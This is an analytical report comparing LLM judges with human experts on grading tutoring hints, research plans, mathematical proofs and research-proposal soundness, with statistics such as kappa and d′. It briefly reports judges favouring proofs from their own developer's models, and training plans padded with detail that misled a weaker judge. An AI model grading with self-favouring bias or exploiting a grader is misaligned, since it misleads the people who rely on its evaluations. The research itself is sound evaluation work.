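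*The Promise and Limits of LLMs in Constructing Proofs and Hints* (Tithi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025), a study of tutoring in formal logic, found a much larger failure on one criterion. DeepSeek-V3 wrote hints for students partway through a proof. Two experienced teaching assistants rated more than 200 of the hints from 1 to 4 on four criteria, and a judge used the same rubric. Consistency means that a hint follows the tutor's rules and fits the student's current position, and clarity means that it is readable and free of irrelevant detail. Justification means that it gives a reason for the suggested step. Subgoaling means that it explains how the step will help with the rest of the proof, without giving away the solution.

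| Criterion | Experts' average | Judge's average | Kappa between experts | Kappa between judge and experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 3.90 | 3.81 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Clarity | 3.09 | 2.92 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Justification | 2.24 | 2.39 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Subgoaling | 1.66 | 2.47 | 0.79 | 0.16 |

These kappas are quadratically weighted, so a disagreement counts in proportion to the square of its size. On average, the judge's scores matched the experts' on consistency and clarity, but were slightly higher on justification and much higher on subgoaling. Of the four criteria, however, justification had the highest kappa between the judge and the experts. On consistency, the judge often disagreed with the experts about individual hints, even though its average matched theirs. The experts gave nearly every hint a high mark for consistency, and such a narrow range tends to lower kappa, but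 their kappa with each other was still 0.85.

On subgoaling, the judge's agreement with the experts was statistically indistinguishable from chance. The experts agreed with each other fairly well, so the criterion can't be hopelessly vague. However, two domain experts had refined the rubric together before the grading, so the raters may have shared an understanding that the written definition doesn't convey. For example, one hint ends by saying that the step brings the student closer to the conclusion. A judge that reads the definition literally could count this as wider context, while a teacher might consider it empty. Unfamiliarity with the experts' unwritten conventions would therefore explain the result at least as well as a tendency to reward polish. Tithi and colleagues don't name the judge, so it's unclear whether it was weaker than the model that wrote the hints.

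### Judges of research plans

Research plans need open criteria because they have no single right answer. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained Qwen-3-30B, a mid-sized open model, to write such plans. They had a language model extract research goals from published papers, and each goal came with ten rubric items. During training, a copy of the model without this training graded the plans, using the rubric and a reference solution, neither of which the plan-writing model could see. For each item, the judge also checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as having a well-justified rationale and no overlooked flaws. The item counted as satisfied only if the judge found no violations.

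Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 research goals, with three experts for each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons, and the average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. The open guidelines appear to have contributed to this improvement. In a smaller version of the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the trained model satisfied 30% of rubric items when the judge used in training had applied both the specific items and the guidelines, 20% when it had applied only the specific items, and 21% when it had applied only the guidelines. A judge no more capable than the original model can therefore give useful feedback on open criteria, even if many of its individual verdicts are wrong.

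Goel and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 compare the same pairs of plans as the experts. They did not measure agreement with experts for the weaker judge that graded during training. The majority verdict of the three judges had a kappa of 0.30 with the experts' majority verdict. GPT-5 alone reached 0.44, and Claude Sonnet 4 only 0.08. The table gives the range across the three judges for each criterion.

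| Criterion | Experts preferring the trained model's plan | Judges' raw agreement with experts | Judges' kappa with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses requirements | 77.1% | 78% to 84% | −0.09 to 0.33 |
| Soundness | 72.5% | 70% to 81% | 0.03 to 0.32 |
| Predicted outcomes | 73.4% | 55% to 79% | −0.05 to 0.41 |
| Clear execution | 43.7% | 50% to 66% | 0.09 to 0.33 |
| Feasibility | 36.4% | 63% to 73% | 0.16 to 0.23 |

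GPT-5's kappa, which corrects for how one-sided the experts' preferences were, is 0.33 on both "addresses requirements" and "clear execution". Goel and colleagues point out that raw agreement is higher on "addresses requirements", which they consider more objective, but the experts' preferences were also much more one-sided on that criterion. A judge that always chose the trained model's plan would have agreed with about 77% of the experts' choices on requirements and only 44% on clear execution. The overall kappas have margins of error of about 0.2, so the study is too small to show whether agreement falls as the criteria become more open.

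The experts may not have agreed much with each other either. All three preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original model's plan for 2. If each expert had chosen the trained model's plan with a probability of 70%, whatever the goal, we would expect about 34 and 3, so these counts are not evidence that the experts agreed about which particular goals the trained model handled better. This check is rough, because tied scores would also reduce the number of unanimous results, and GPT-5 would have been very unlikely to reach a kappa of 0.44 if the experts' majority verdicts were pure noise. Still, a kappa of 0.30 is weaker evidence of a poor judge here than it would be on a criterion where experts agree closely.

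The judges were much stricter than the experts when marking individual rubric items. They passed only 2% to 11% of the items that the experts failed, but they also failed 51% to 78% of the items that the experts passed. A low rate of leniency is therefore not enough to show that a judge can recognise a sound plan. The experts tended to accept an item if the plan addressed it even imperfectly, while the judges were instructed to look for violations. The judges also agreed with each other less on overlooked flaws and justification than on whether a plan covered an item.

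### Agreement through shared cues

Some of the agreement in these studies may come from cues that tend to accompany the right verdict. In the mathematics study by Xie and colleagues, the final answer could be such a cue. Solutions with a correct final answer satisfied 74% of the checks for recommended steps, while solutions with a wrong one satisfied 25%. A grader could therefore match about three quarters of the judge's verdicts on these steps by marking every step present when the final answer was right and absent when it was wrong. The judge agreed with the human marks more often than this, 89% of the time, so it probably did look at the steps, but a grader could reach much of that agreement without reading them.

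Length may play a similar role in research reports. Sharma and colleagues found correlations of 0.24 to 0.28 between length and score for two of the three research agents. Longer reports may score higher because they contain more of the required information, or because the judges favour length even when they mark specific criteria. Sharma and colleagues say that separating these explanations would require experiments that vary a report's length while keeping its information constant.

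Goel and colleagues limited research plans to 750 words, but this didn't remove every cue. As training went on, the weaker judge's scores for specificity kept rising, while Claude Sonnet 4's eventually stopped improving. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues suspect was misleading the weaker judge. The weaker judge's scores for cost and effort efficiency also rose, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell. The experts' verdicts on feasibility support the stronger judge. They saw plans from an earlier stage of training, before the two judges' overall scores diverged, and already preferred the original model's plans on feasibility in 64% of comparisons.

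## How closely judges agree with mathematicians on the rigor of proofs

Proofs offer an unusually clear test of whether judges can apply open criteria, because a mathematician who finds a gap can point to the step and usually convince a colleague, whereas two lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether a memo is thorough. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) collected 5,062 proofs of competition problems, written by six language models. Thirteen graders with experience at or near International Mathematical Olympiad level marked the proofs as correct or incorrect. Two graders independently marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. Most of the disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error. If these proofs were typical of the corpus, in which 43% were correct, the kappa was about 0.80. Akyürek and colleagues found a kappa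 of only 0.59 between experts in law and finance.

When judges only have to decide whether a proof is correct, some do about as well as these graders. GPT-5 was right on 90.8% of proofs by the graders' standard. Dekoninck and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the corpus, and it reached 88.1%. This model is small compared with most of the models that wrote the proofs, so a weak judge can learn to give the right verdict on most competition proofs. But its accuracy doesn't show how it reaches those verdicts. All the training proofs came from six models, so it may have learned which writing habits tend to accompany those models' errors.

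### Passing flawed proofs in university mathematics

QEDBench, a study of university-level proofs by Gonzalez and colleagues, found a larger gap between judges and experts. It has 272 problems from ten fields, including analysis, combinatorics and graph theory. Five models attempted every problem: GPT-5 Pro and o3-deep-research from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.0 Pro from Google, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2. A team of 48 experts with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs. Two experts graded each proof where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Seven AI judges then graded the same proofs.

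Whether a proof passes on the marking scale depends on its rigor. A complete proof scores 1, and a proof that leaves one small point unexplained scores 0.9 and still passes. A proof with one isolated logical error scores 0.75 and fails. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while GPT-5.2 Pro passed 74.1%, DeepSeek-V3 72.2% and Llama 4 Maverick 90.2%.

The table shows how often each of these three judges passed flawed proofs (leniency, as before) and failed sound ones (harshness). Each judge graded every proof twice, once with a rubric for experts and once with one for a particular course. Two of the harshness rates follow from the published pass rates. The last two columns give each judge's discrimination (d′) and threshold (c), which is lower for more lenient judges.

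| Judge | Rubric | Leniency | Harshness | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Expert | 38.0% | 8.7% | 1.67 | −0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Course | 34.4% | 11.0% | 1.63 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Expert | 39.6% | 12.3% | 1.42 | −0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Course | 35.1% | 16.1% | 1.37 | −0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Expert | 74.8% | 2.5% | 1.30 | −1.32 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Course | 72.1% | 3.4% | 1.24 | −1.21 |

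Llama 4 Maverick passed almost twice as many flawed proofs as DeepSeek-V3, but it was only slightly worse at telling sound proofs from flawed ones. The two differ mostly in their threshold for passing a proof, so a stricter pass mark could make Maverick much less lenient, though it could not make any of the three judges reliable. Strong judges can be lenient towards flawed proofs too. GPT-5.2 Pro was the best at telling sound proofs from flawed ones and is newer than all five models that wrote the proofs, but it still passed more than a third of the flawed ones.

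Some of these errors are close calls. The leniency rate counts passing a proof with one isolated error the same as passing a worthless one, and many of the analysis proofs had only one or a few subtle gaps. The Open Proof Corpus's grading guidelines allowed some omissions and mistakes in proofs marked correct, which may partly explain why judges agreed with its graders more often.

Judges in QEDBench also made errors on clear-cut cases. One algebra problem asked for a proof of a false statement. Some models' proofs relied on the false claim that polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain, a ring in which every ideal consists of the multiples of a single element. The ideal generated by x and y is a standard textbook counterexample, because no single polynomial generates it. The experts failed these proofs, but nearly every judge gave them 0.9.

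In another problem, half of the statement to be proved was false. DeepSeek-V3 acknowledged that one answer contained a valid counterexample, but marked it down to 0.75 for not proving what the problem asked. GPT-5.2 Pro gave 0.25 or 0.5 to answers that contained only the problem and an error message, although an answer with no proof should earn 0. It explained one of these marks as credit for the problem statement and formatting. Literal or careless use of the scale explains these marks better than a preference for impressive writing does, because an error message isn't polished mathematics.

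Gonzalez and colleagues looked for a weakness of that kind by correlating the judges' scores with how densely each proof used LaTeX, the language in which mathematicians typeset formulas. The correlation was 0.169 for Qwen 2.5 Max, 0.157 for Llama 4 Maverick and −0.036 for GPT-5.2 Pro. The positive correlations are weak, since density accounts for less than 3% of the variation in either judge's scores. If they arose because better proofs used more formulas, GPT-5.2 Pro, whose scores followed the experts' most closely, should have shown a positive correlation too. The two more lenient judges therefore probably give dense notation some undeserved credit, though far too little to explain most of their leniency.

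GPT-5.2 Pro may have had an advantage in these comparisons because it drafted the rubrics, which the experts then revised. The study found that judges showed almost no tendency to favour proofs from their own model family, but a judge could still have an advantage in applying a rubric it helped write.

All the judges in this section are models from 2025 or earlier, and models have become much better at writing proofs since then. Raw agreement becomes less informative as proofs improve, because a judge can agree with experts on most of them by passing everything. Experts already passed 86.4% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs in QEDBench, so such a judge would agree with them that often on that model's work. Across all the proofs, GPT-5.2 Pro agreed with the experts only about 82% of the time.

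### Changing the rubric

The two QEDBench rubrics differ in what a proof may take for granted. The expert rubric allows proofs to use standard graduate-level theorems and skip steps that a specialist would find trivial. The course rubric penalises proofs that use advanced results without deriving them. Gonzalez and colleagues give the dominated convergence theorem as an example. A proof that cites this theorem to swap a limit and an integral, as in the exercise at the start of this report, could earn full marks under the expert rubric but lose marks under the course rubric.

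Changing the rubric had little effect on agreement with the experts. For GPT-5.2 Pro, the correlation fell from 0.69 with the expert rubric to 0.67 with the course rubric, and the average error rose from 0.13 to 0.14. Gonzalez and colleagues call this "rubric insensitivity". They conclude that the model grades largely by its own standard for a correct proof, whatever its instructions, and that more detailed prompts will therefore do little to improve judges.

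The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the experts graded only with the expert rubric. A judge that followed the course rubric perfectly would disagree with them about every proof that relied on a forbidden theorem. If there were many such proofs, that judge's correlation with the experts should have fallen noticeably. If there were only a few, the correlation would have barely changed whether the judge followed the course rubric or ignored it, so a small fall is compatible with either.

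The published examples suggest that the two rubrics often lead to the same grade. One problem is about a path through a series of large sets of vertices in a graph. Both rubrics require the same induction argument, based on the same inequality, for full marks. In another problem, about permutations, a proof can pair off permutations or use generating functions under either rubric. The main difference is that the course rubric doesn't allow advanced algebra without explanation, so a proof by either of the usual methods should score about the same under both.

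All three judges in the table also became slightly stricter, as they should have, while their discrimination hardly changed. The average mark for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs fell from 0.957 to 0.926. DeepSeek-V3's harshness rose from 12.3% to 16.1%, which Gonzalez and colleagues attribute partly to the judge applying the new restriction. Some of those extra rejections may have been correct under the course rubric, although they count them as errors.

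A better test would be to have experts regrade the proofs with the course rubric. An easier one would be to find the proofs that use a forbidden theorem and check whether the judges lowered their marks for only those proofs.

### What a marking scheme adds

A marking scheme written for a specific problem can improve a judge's agreement with experts much more than a general instruction to be rigorous. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, tested this with ProofBench, a set of 145 problems from six mathematics competitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote a proof for every problem, and experts marked the 435 proofs from 0 to 7. Of these proofs, 41% were marked by two experts, whose marks differed by at most one point in 87.5% of cases.

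Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes from reference solutions. One scheme gives 2 points for showing that two polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position, 2 more for deducing that a third polynomial has two consecutive zero coefficients, and so on. Such a scheme turns much of an open criterion into an answer key, though the judge must still decide whether each step is sound. The table shows each judge's average error in points for each set of materials it received besides the problem and the proof. The last two columns show how far each judge's marks were above or below the experts' on average.

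| Judge | No extra material | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both | Bias, no extra material | Bias, marking scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 | +0.92 | −0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 | +1.03 | −0.18 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 | +1.57 | +0.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 | +1.50 | +0.15 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.63 | 1.86 | 1.35 | 1.53 | +2.36 | +0.04 |
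| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 | +2.58 | +0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 | +2.61 | +1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.95 | 3.19 | 3.19 | 3.21 | +3.90 | +3.15 |

The experts' marks averaged about 2.4 out of 7, so a judge that gave every proof zero would have had an average error of about 2.4 points. With no extra material, the last four judges in the table had larger average errors than that. Llama 3.1 70B did worse than the all-zero judge in every condition, and its marks with no extra material averaged more than 6.

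The marking scheme narrowed the gap between most of the judges. DeepSeek-R1's error was 1.16 points larger than o3's without extra material and only 0.23 points larger with the scheme. The scheme also improved DeepSeek-R1's ranking of the three proofs of the same problem, raising its rank correlation with the experts from 0.10 to 0.45, while o3's rose only from 0.44 to 0.48. For o3, the scheme mainly corrected overly generous grading. Llama 3.1 70B gained much less, so a judge needs some minimum skill to use a scheme.

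A reference solution helped judges less than a marking scheme did, and adding a solution to the scheme improved only o3's grading. A solution shows one way to solve the problem, but the judge still has to decide how much credit to give an incomplete attempt.

Some of the benefit came from using the same scheme as the experts. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 the reference solution and a newly generated scheme instead, its error rose from 0.96 to between 1.16 and 1.20, which was still lower than the 1.33 with the reference solution alone. More than half of the original scheme's added benefit therefore came from its being the one the experts had used.

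When the judges were told to follow the scheme strictly, the errors of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by about 0.1 points, mostly because the two models graded less generously. But both became slightly worse at ranking proofs. The same instruction made o3 too harsh and less accurate.

Ma and colleagues named their best judge ProofGrader. It takes the median of five marks from o3, which receives the scheme and the reference solution, and its average error is 0.93 points. They also had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and used ProofGrader to choose the best proof for each problem. Its choices averaged 4.14 points. Perfect choices would have averaged 4.62, and those of a judge that could only mark proofs as correct or incorrect averaged 2.48.

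ProofGrader still gave 10.8% of proofs at least two points too many. Ma and colleagues read 50 of its worst misjudgments, including scores that were too high and too low, and called one recurring problem "appearance-of-completeness". A proof would have the sections and lemmas expected by the marking scheme, but its central claim was false. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro built an elaborate argument about paths but never checked that the paths don't cross, which the argument required. ProofGrader rewarded the overall construction despite this gap.

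Judges without extra material made similar mistakes. Without the scheme and reference solution, o3 gave one proof of a Putnam problem 7 points. With them, it noticed that a key inequality fails in some cases and gave the proof 1 point. Ma and colleagues examined the 20 proofs on which these two versions of o3 disagreed most, and found that 80% combined sophisticated presentation with a fundamental error. The presentation may have misled o3, but most proofs by these models probably look sophisticated, including the flawed ones that o3 marked correctly. We can't tell whether presentation caused the mistakes without knowing how common it was among those correctly marked proofs. The comparison shows more clearly that o3 missed errors it could find when given the scheme and reference solution.

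### Why weak proofs get too many marks

Judges make their largest errors when grading mostly failed attempts. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had eleven models attempt the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, four times each. Expert graders gave an average of 4.6 points out of 42. Three AI judges received a marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a graded answer. On average, o4-mini gave 9.4 points, Claude 3.7 gave 17.5 and o3-mini gave 18.7. o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points, while the experts gave them 0.9.

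A judge that picked each mark at random between 0 and 7 would give an average total of 21, close to what o3-mini gave. This suggests that o3-mini could hardly tell which attempts made progress. Petrov and colleagues suspect that presentation influenced its marks. It gave its lowest marks to two models that often presented several attempts or a chaotic argument, and its highest to QwQ, which tended to write simpler solutions. The experts gave all three models 2 points or fewer.

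Judges that grade with some skill can also overscore. *RefGrader*, by Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on 90 of its own proofs of very hard olympiad problems, without a reference solution or a marking scheme. The judge's marks correlated at 0.60 with the human marks, but their average error was 1.76 points, slightly more than the 1.68 that a judge would get by always giving the average human mark. Most of the overscoring was on proofs that deserved between 0 and 4 points, while marks for nearly complete proofs were more accurate. The judge would have done well if it had only needed to decide whether a proof was correct.

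Mahdavi and colleagues' explanation is that a judge checks a complete proof by following the argument to the end, but scoring an incomplete one requires knowing how much work remains on that route, which is hard if the judge couldn't finish the proof itself. Their method therefore groups several reference solutions, finds the group closest to the answer being graded, and builds a marking scheme from that group. The resulting marks agree better with the human graders.

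A judge can overscore weak proofs without being impressed by their polish. A mark can't go below zero, so any random error in the mark of a worthless proof must raise it. A judge that can check little of a proof also does best to hedge by guessing nearer the average, which raises the marks of weak proofs and lowers those of strong ones. In ProofBench, o3 showed the pattern we'd expect from hedging. Without extra material, it overmarked the weakest proofs by 1.7 points and gave the strongest ones 0.8 points less than it did with the marking scheme and reference solution. Llama 3.1 70B gave marks averaging more than 6 when the average proof deserved 2.4, which hedging can't explain. It either had a very low standard or took the proofs at face value.

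In QEDBench, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 higher than the experts did in combinatorics but only 0.11 higher overall, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that judges reward combinatorial arguments that merely look rigorous. The limits of the scale may also explain part of this apparent difference between fields, because a judge that gives nearly everything a high mark inflates scores most where the proofs are worst. The models wrote many bad proofs in combinatorics, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only 27.3% of the problems.

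### Why averages can agree when single grades do not

Judges appear to agree with experts much more closely when researchers compare average marks for whole models instead of marks for single proofs. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built an automatic grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro for IMO-ProofBench, a set of 30 basic and 30 advanced olympiad problems. The grader receives a reference solution and grading guidelines. For 14 public models, its average marks correlated with the experts' averages at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Across 170 internal Google systems, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87.

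These figures are a poor measure of agreement on single proofs. Luong and colleagues also had models sort 1,000 proofs into four quality categories, this time without a reference solution or guidelines. The best model, o3, chose the experts' category for 54.0% of the proofs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 44.3%. Random guessing would be right for about 25%. Part of the difference between these results and the earlier figures comes from the missing reference solution and guidelines, and the rest comes from the averaging in the earlier figures.

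A simple calculation shows how much averaging can hide. Suppose the judge's errors on different proofs are independent. If the true average marks of the models have a standard deviation of s, the errors on single proofs have a standard deviation of e, and each model writes n proofs, then the correlation between the judge's averages and the true ones is

r = s / √(s² + e²/n)

On the basic problems, the experts' average marks for the 14 models ranged from 11.9% to 89.0% of the available points, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points on the 7-point scale. With 30 proofs per model, the judge could be off by about 2.6 points per proof and its average marks for the models would still have a correlation of 0.96 with the experts'. For the advanced problems, the equivalent error is about 2.5 points. An error of that size is often the difference between a nearly complete proof and a fragment.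 Both figures are estimates of how inaccurate the judge could have been, not measurements of its errors.

The formula also shows why the correlation depends on which models researchers compare. If the models' true averages are closer together, s is smaller and the same errors lower the correlation more. This may be one reason the correlation is lower among the internal systems.

Averaging over more attempts doesn't remove errors that favour particular models. In the USA Olympiad study, each model's average covers 24 attempts, but the correlation between the judges' and experts' published averages is only 0.65 for o4-mini, 0.29 for Claude 3.7 and 0.18 for o3-mini. The o4-mini judge was the closest to the experts' marks, yet it favoured proofs by models from OpenAI, its own developer, by 41.3%. It gave o1-pro 12.8 points, while the experts gave 1.2.

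A judge that favors certain systems can appear more accurate if experts also rate those systems highly. Ma and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro overmarked its own proofs by 1.42 points on average, while its marks for o3's proofs were almost unbiased. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also the judge in IMO-ProofBench, where the experts gave their three highest averages on the basic problems to systems built on Gemini models. If the judge favored those systems, part of its agreement with the experts' ranking would come from bias. Luong and colleagues recommend that people check individual grades, because their judge sometimes misses high-level logical errors or marks down correct but unusual solutions.

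### When judges are stricter than experts

In some settings judges mark proofs down more than experts do, usually for leaving out steps. Although most judges in QEDBench were too generous overall, DeepSeek-V3's scores in complex analysis were 0.14 below the experts' and Grok 4's were 0.15 below. A standard exercise in this field is to integrate a function around a closed curve and show that part of the integral vanishes as the curve grows. Experts often accept that it vanishes without a written estimate, and Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the judges penalised the omission. However, the models that wrote the proofs did well in this field, and a judge's errors can take many marks from a nearly perfect proof but add few. The lower scores could therefore come partly from ordinary grading mistakes.

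Clearer evidence of excessive strictness comes from a university course. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, compared o3-mini with teaching assistants on 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question. A graduate assistant, an undergraduate assistant and the o3-mini judge each chose a level from the rubric for every part. Within the judge, two copies of o3-mini proposed grades and a third picked between them.

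| Graders compared | Agreement on solution quality | Agreement on writing quality | Agreement on solution quality, last part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate and undergraduate | 87% | 95% | 93% |
| Graduate and judge | 67% | 82% | 33% |
| Undergraduate and judge | 63% | 79% | 33% |

When the assistants disagreed with each other, one of them had often missed an error. When the judge disagreed with them, it had often found a real mistake but treated it as more serious than they did. The judge also lowered grades for skipped steps that the course allowed, and sometimes for approaches that differed from the instructor's solution. Agreement fell most on later parts, where the grader has to decide how much an earlier mistake should count. The study covers one question and one judge, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

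These errors are consistent with judges not knowing conventions that experts never wrote down. The assistants knew which steps a student on this course could leave out, but the rubric didn't list them. Mahinpei and colleagues recommend stating such conventions explicitly, along with how serious each kind of error is.

ProofGrader was too harsh in similar ways, even though it had a detailed marking scheme. It gave 12.2% of proofs at least two points too few, slightly more than it overmarked. In one proof, the author had mislabelled a point in a diagram, and the judge treated every later statement about angles as unproved. It also deducted marks for failed attempts that the author had abandoned before giving a correct proof, while the experts graded the final argument. Sometimes it counted a single flaw twice.

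The same model can be too lenient in one setting and too strict in another. When o3-mini had a marking scheme and a solution, it gave far too many points to language models' failed olympiad proofs, but when it had a rubric and a solution, it graded students too strictly. Reliance on presentation could explain the contrast, because language models almost always present their proofs as complete, while students may write less fluently. But the olympiad problems were also much harder, most of the language models' proofs deserved almost no points, and the two studies used different scales and prompts. To test whether presentation matters, researchers would have to give the judge the same argument in both styles.

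## How closely judges agree with researchers on whether a method is sound

A missing control or an unfair comparison is usually weaker evidence against a study than a gap is against a proof, because it means only that the result might have another explanation. Such doubts are most useful before anyone runs the study, when there are no results to help assess them. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can judge machine-learning research at that stage.

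### Proposals without results

Ho and colleagues started with 35,209 papers submitted between 2022 and 2026 to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. ICLR reviewers score a paper's soundness separately from its overall rating. Ho and colleagues kept only papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and agreed closely, then labelled a paper sound if its average soundness score was at least 3 out of 4 and unsound if it was at most 2. Dropping the papers in between left 1,099, of which 641 were labelled sound and 458 unsound.

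Gemini 2.5 Pro then turned each paper into a proposal by extracting the hypothesis and planned experiments in close to the original wording and leaving out the results. Two other models checked the proposals against the papers, and Ho and colleagues discarded any proposal with less than 70% of its claims supported. One unsound proposal is to replace a standard component of neural networks with the absolute-value function, partly because this should suit image generation. The plan is to test the idea only on pictures of handwritten digits and compare the generated images by eye.

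Twelve judges read the hypothesis and experiments, wrote a justification, and rated the proposal's rigor as high or low. The standard prompt defined high rigor as a clear and meaningful hypothesis with controlled experiments, appropriate baselines and suitable metrics. This criterion is open because the judge must decide which baselines are appropriate for the hypothesis. The papers came from a conference, not a stronger model, so the relevant comparison is with human researchers.

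On average, the judges approved 91.8% of the sound proposals and 74.0% of the unsound ones. Nine of the twelve judges rejected less than 30% of the unsound proposals, and Llama-3.3-70B rejected only 2.0%. GPT-5.4 rejected the most, at 64.6%.

### What a stricter prompt changed

Ho and colleagues repeated the test, this time instructing the judges to choose "low" unless the evidence of rigor was unambiguous, and to penalise missing controls, weak baselines and vague methods. The average rejection rate for unsound proposals rose from 26.0% to 80.1%, but the approval rate for sound ones fell from 91.8% to 36.2%, and GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal.

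If the judges had recognised the flaws and had only been too generous, the stricter prompt should have removed many of the wrong approvals at a modest cost in sound proposals. The average rates give these values of d′, the measure of discrimination:

standard prompt: z(0.918) − z(0.740) = 1.39 − 0.64 = 0.75

strict prompt: z(0.362) − z(0.199) = −0.35 + 0.85 = 0.49

The strict prompt moved the threshold, c, from about −1.0 to +0.6, making lenient judges harsh but no better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones.

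The apparent fall in d′ is only a rough guide, because averaging the rates of very different judges before applying the formula distorts the result. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini rejected nearly everything under the strict prompt, which lowers both averages but doesn't show what the two models could distinguish. For the other ten judges, calculating d′ for each and then averaging gives 0.85 with the standard prompt and 0.64 with the strict one. The table shows seven of the twelve judges.

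| Judge | Unsound approved, standard | Sound approved, standard | d′, standard | Unsound approved, strict | Sound approved, strict | d′, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 86.2% | 84.6% | −0.07 | 49.7% | 47.0% | −0.07 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.0% | 99.4% | 0.46 | 60.7% | 76.1% | 0.44 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 73.4% | 90.6% | 0.69 | 4.4% | 16.8% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 1.04 | 0.0% | 0.0% | undefined |
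| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.3% | 98.1% | 1.22 | 23.6% | 60.4% | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.8% | 94.8% | 1.30 | 5.6% | 18.8% | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 1.33 | 27.8% | 66.4% | 1.01 |

Llama-3.3-70B's change was the closest to a pure shift in threshold. It went from approving almost all the proposals to approving about two thirds of them, and its d′ barely changed. Kimi-Linear-48B did not distinguish sound proposals from unsound ones under either prompt.

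GPT-5.4 rejected the most unsound proposals under the standard prompt, more than twice as many as Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus was better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. Opus rejected fewer because it was too lenient. These differences explain why the strict prompt raised Opus's macro F1 from 60.2% to 69.1% and cut GPT-5.4's from 69.6% to 29.4%. Even a judge with a d′ of 1.33 would be right only about 75% of the time, given a neutral threshold and equal numbers of sound and unsound proposals.

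Giving a judge access to earlier research didn't solve the problem. Ho and colleagues tested ScholarEval, a system that searches the literature on each proposed method and scores its soundness from 0 to 10. With a pass mark of 5 or 6, it approved every proposal. With a pass mark of 8, it approved 73.3% of the sound proposals and 66.0% of the unsound ones. Ho and colleagues consider this a modest improvement, because macro F1 was higher than for either prompt on the same 350 proposals. But ScholarEval was worse than the standard prompt at telling sound proposals from unsound ones, with a d′ of about 0.2 compared with about 0.6. Its F1 was higher because its approvals and rejections were better balanced.

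### Whether the judges read only surface cues

Ho and colleagues also tested different sizes of one model family, Qwen3.5. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, rejected 31.0% of unsound proposals, while the 35-billion model rejected 19.2%. They correctly conclude that larger models become more permissive, but the 35-billion model was also better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. It approved 92.8% of sound proposals, compared with 71.8% for the smallest model, and its d′ was 0.59 rather than 0.08. The smallest model rejected more unsound proposals only because it rejected more proposals of both kinds.

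The leniency doesn't seem to come from training models to be agreeable. The 35-billion-parameter model rejected 19.0% of unsound proposals before instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests, and 19.2% after it. The judges also weren't simply remembering famous papers, since masking the names of methods changed the average rates by only about one percentage point.

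Ho and colleagues tried simple rules to see whether superficial features could explain the results. One rule was to approve a proposal if it was longer than a cutoff halfway between the average lengths of sound and unsound proposals. Others used the number of experiments or the number of stated risks.

| Rule | Unsound rejected | Sound approved | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 58.5% | 63.3% | 0.55 |
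| Number of experiments | 64.4% | 52.3% | 0.43 |
| Number of stated risks | 57.4% | 51.8% | 0.23 |
| Average of the 12 judges | 26.1% | 91.9% | 0.76 |

The rules wrongly reject many sound proposals, while the judges wrongly approve many unsound ones. Ho and colleagues take this as a sign that shallow features don't explain the judges' optimism. But the difference could just come from the threshold, since a judge that relied entirely on length would also approve most unsound proposals if its cutoff were low enough. The rules do show that length helps distinguish sound from unsound proposals in this collection, and does so better than Llama-3.3-70B or Kimi-Linear-48B. A better test would check whether the judges approve longer proposals more often among those with the same label.

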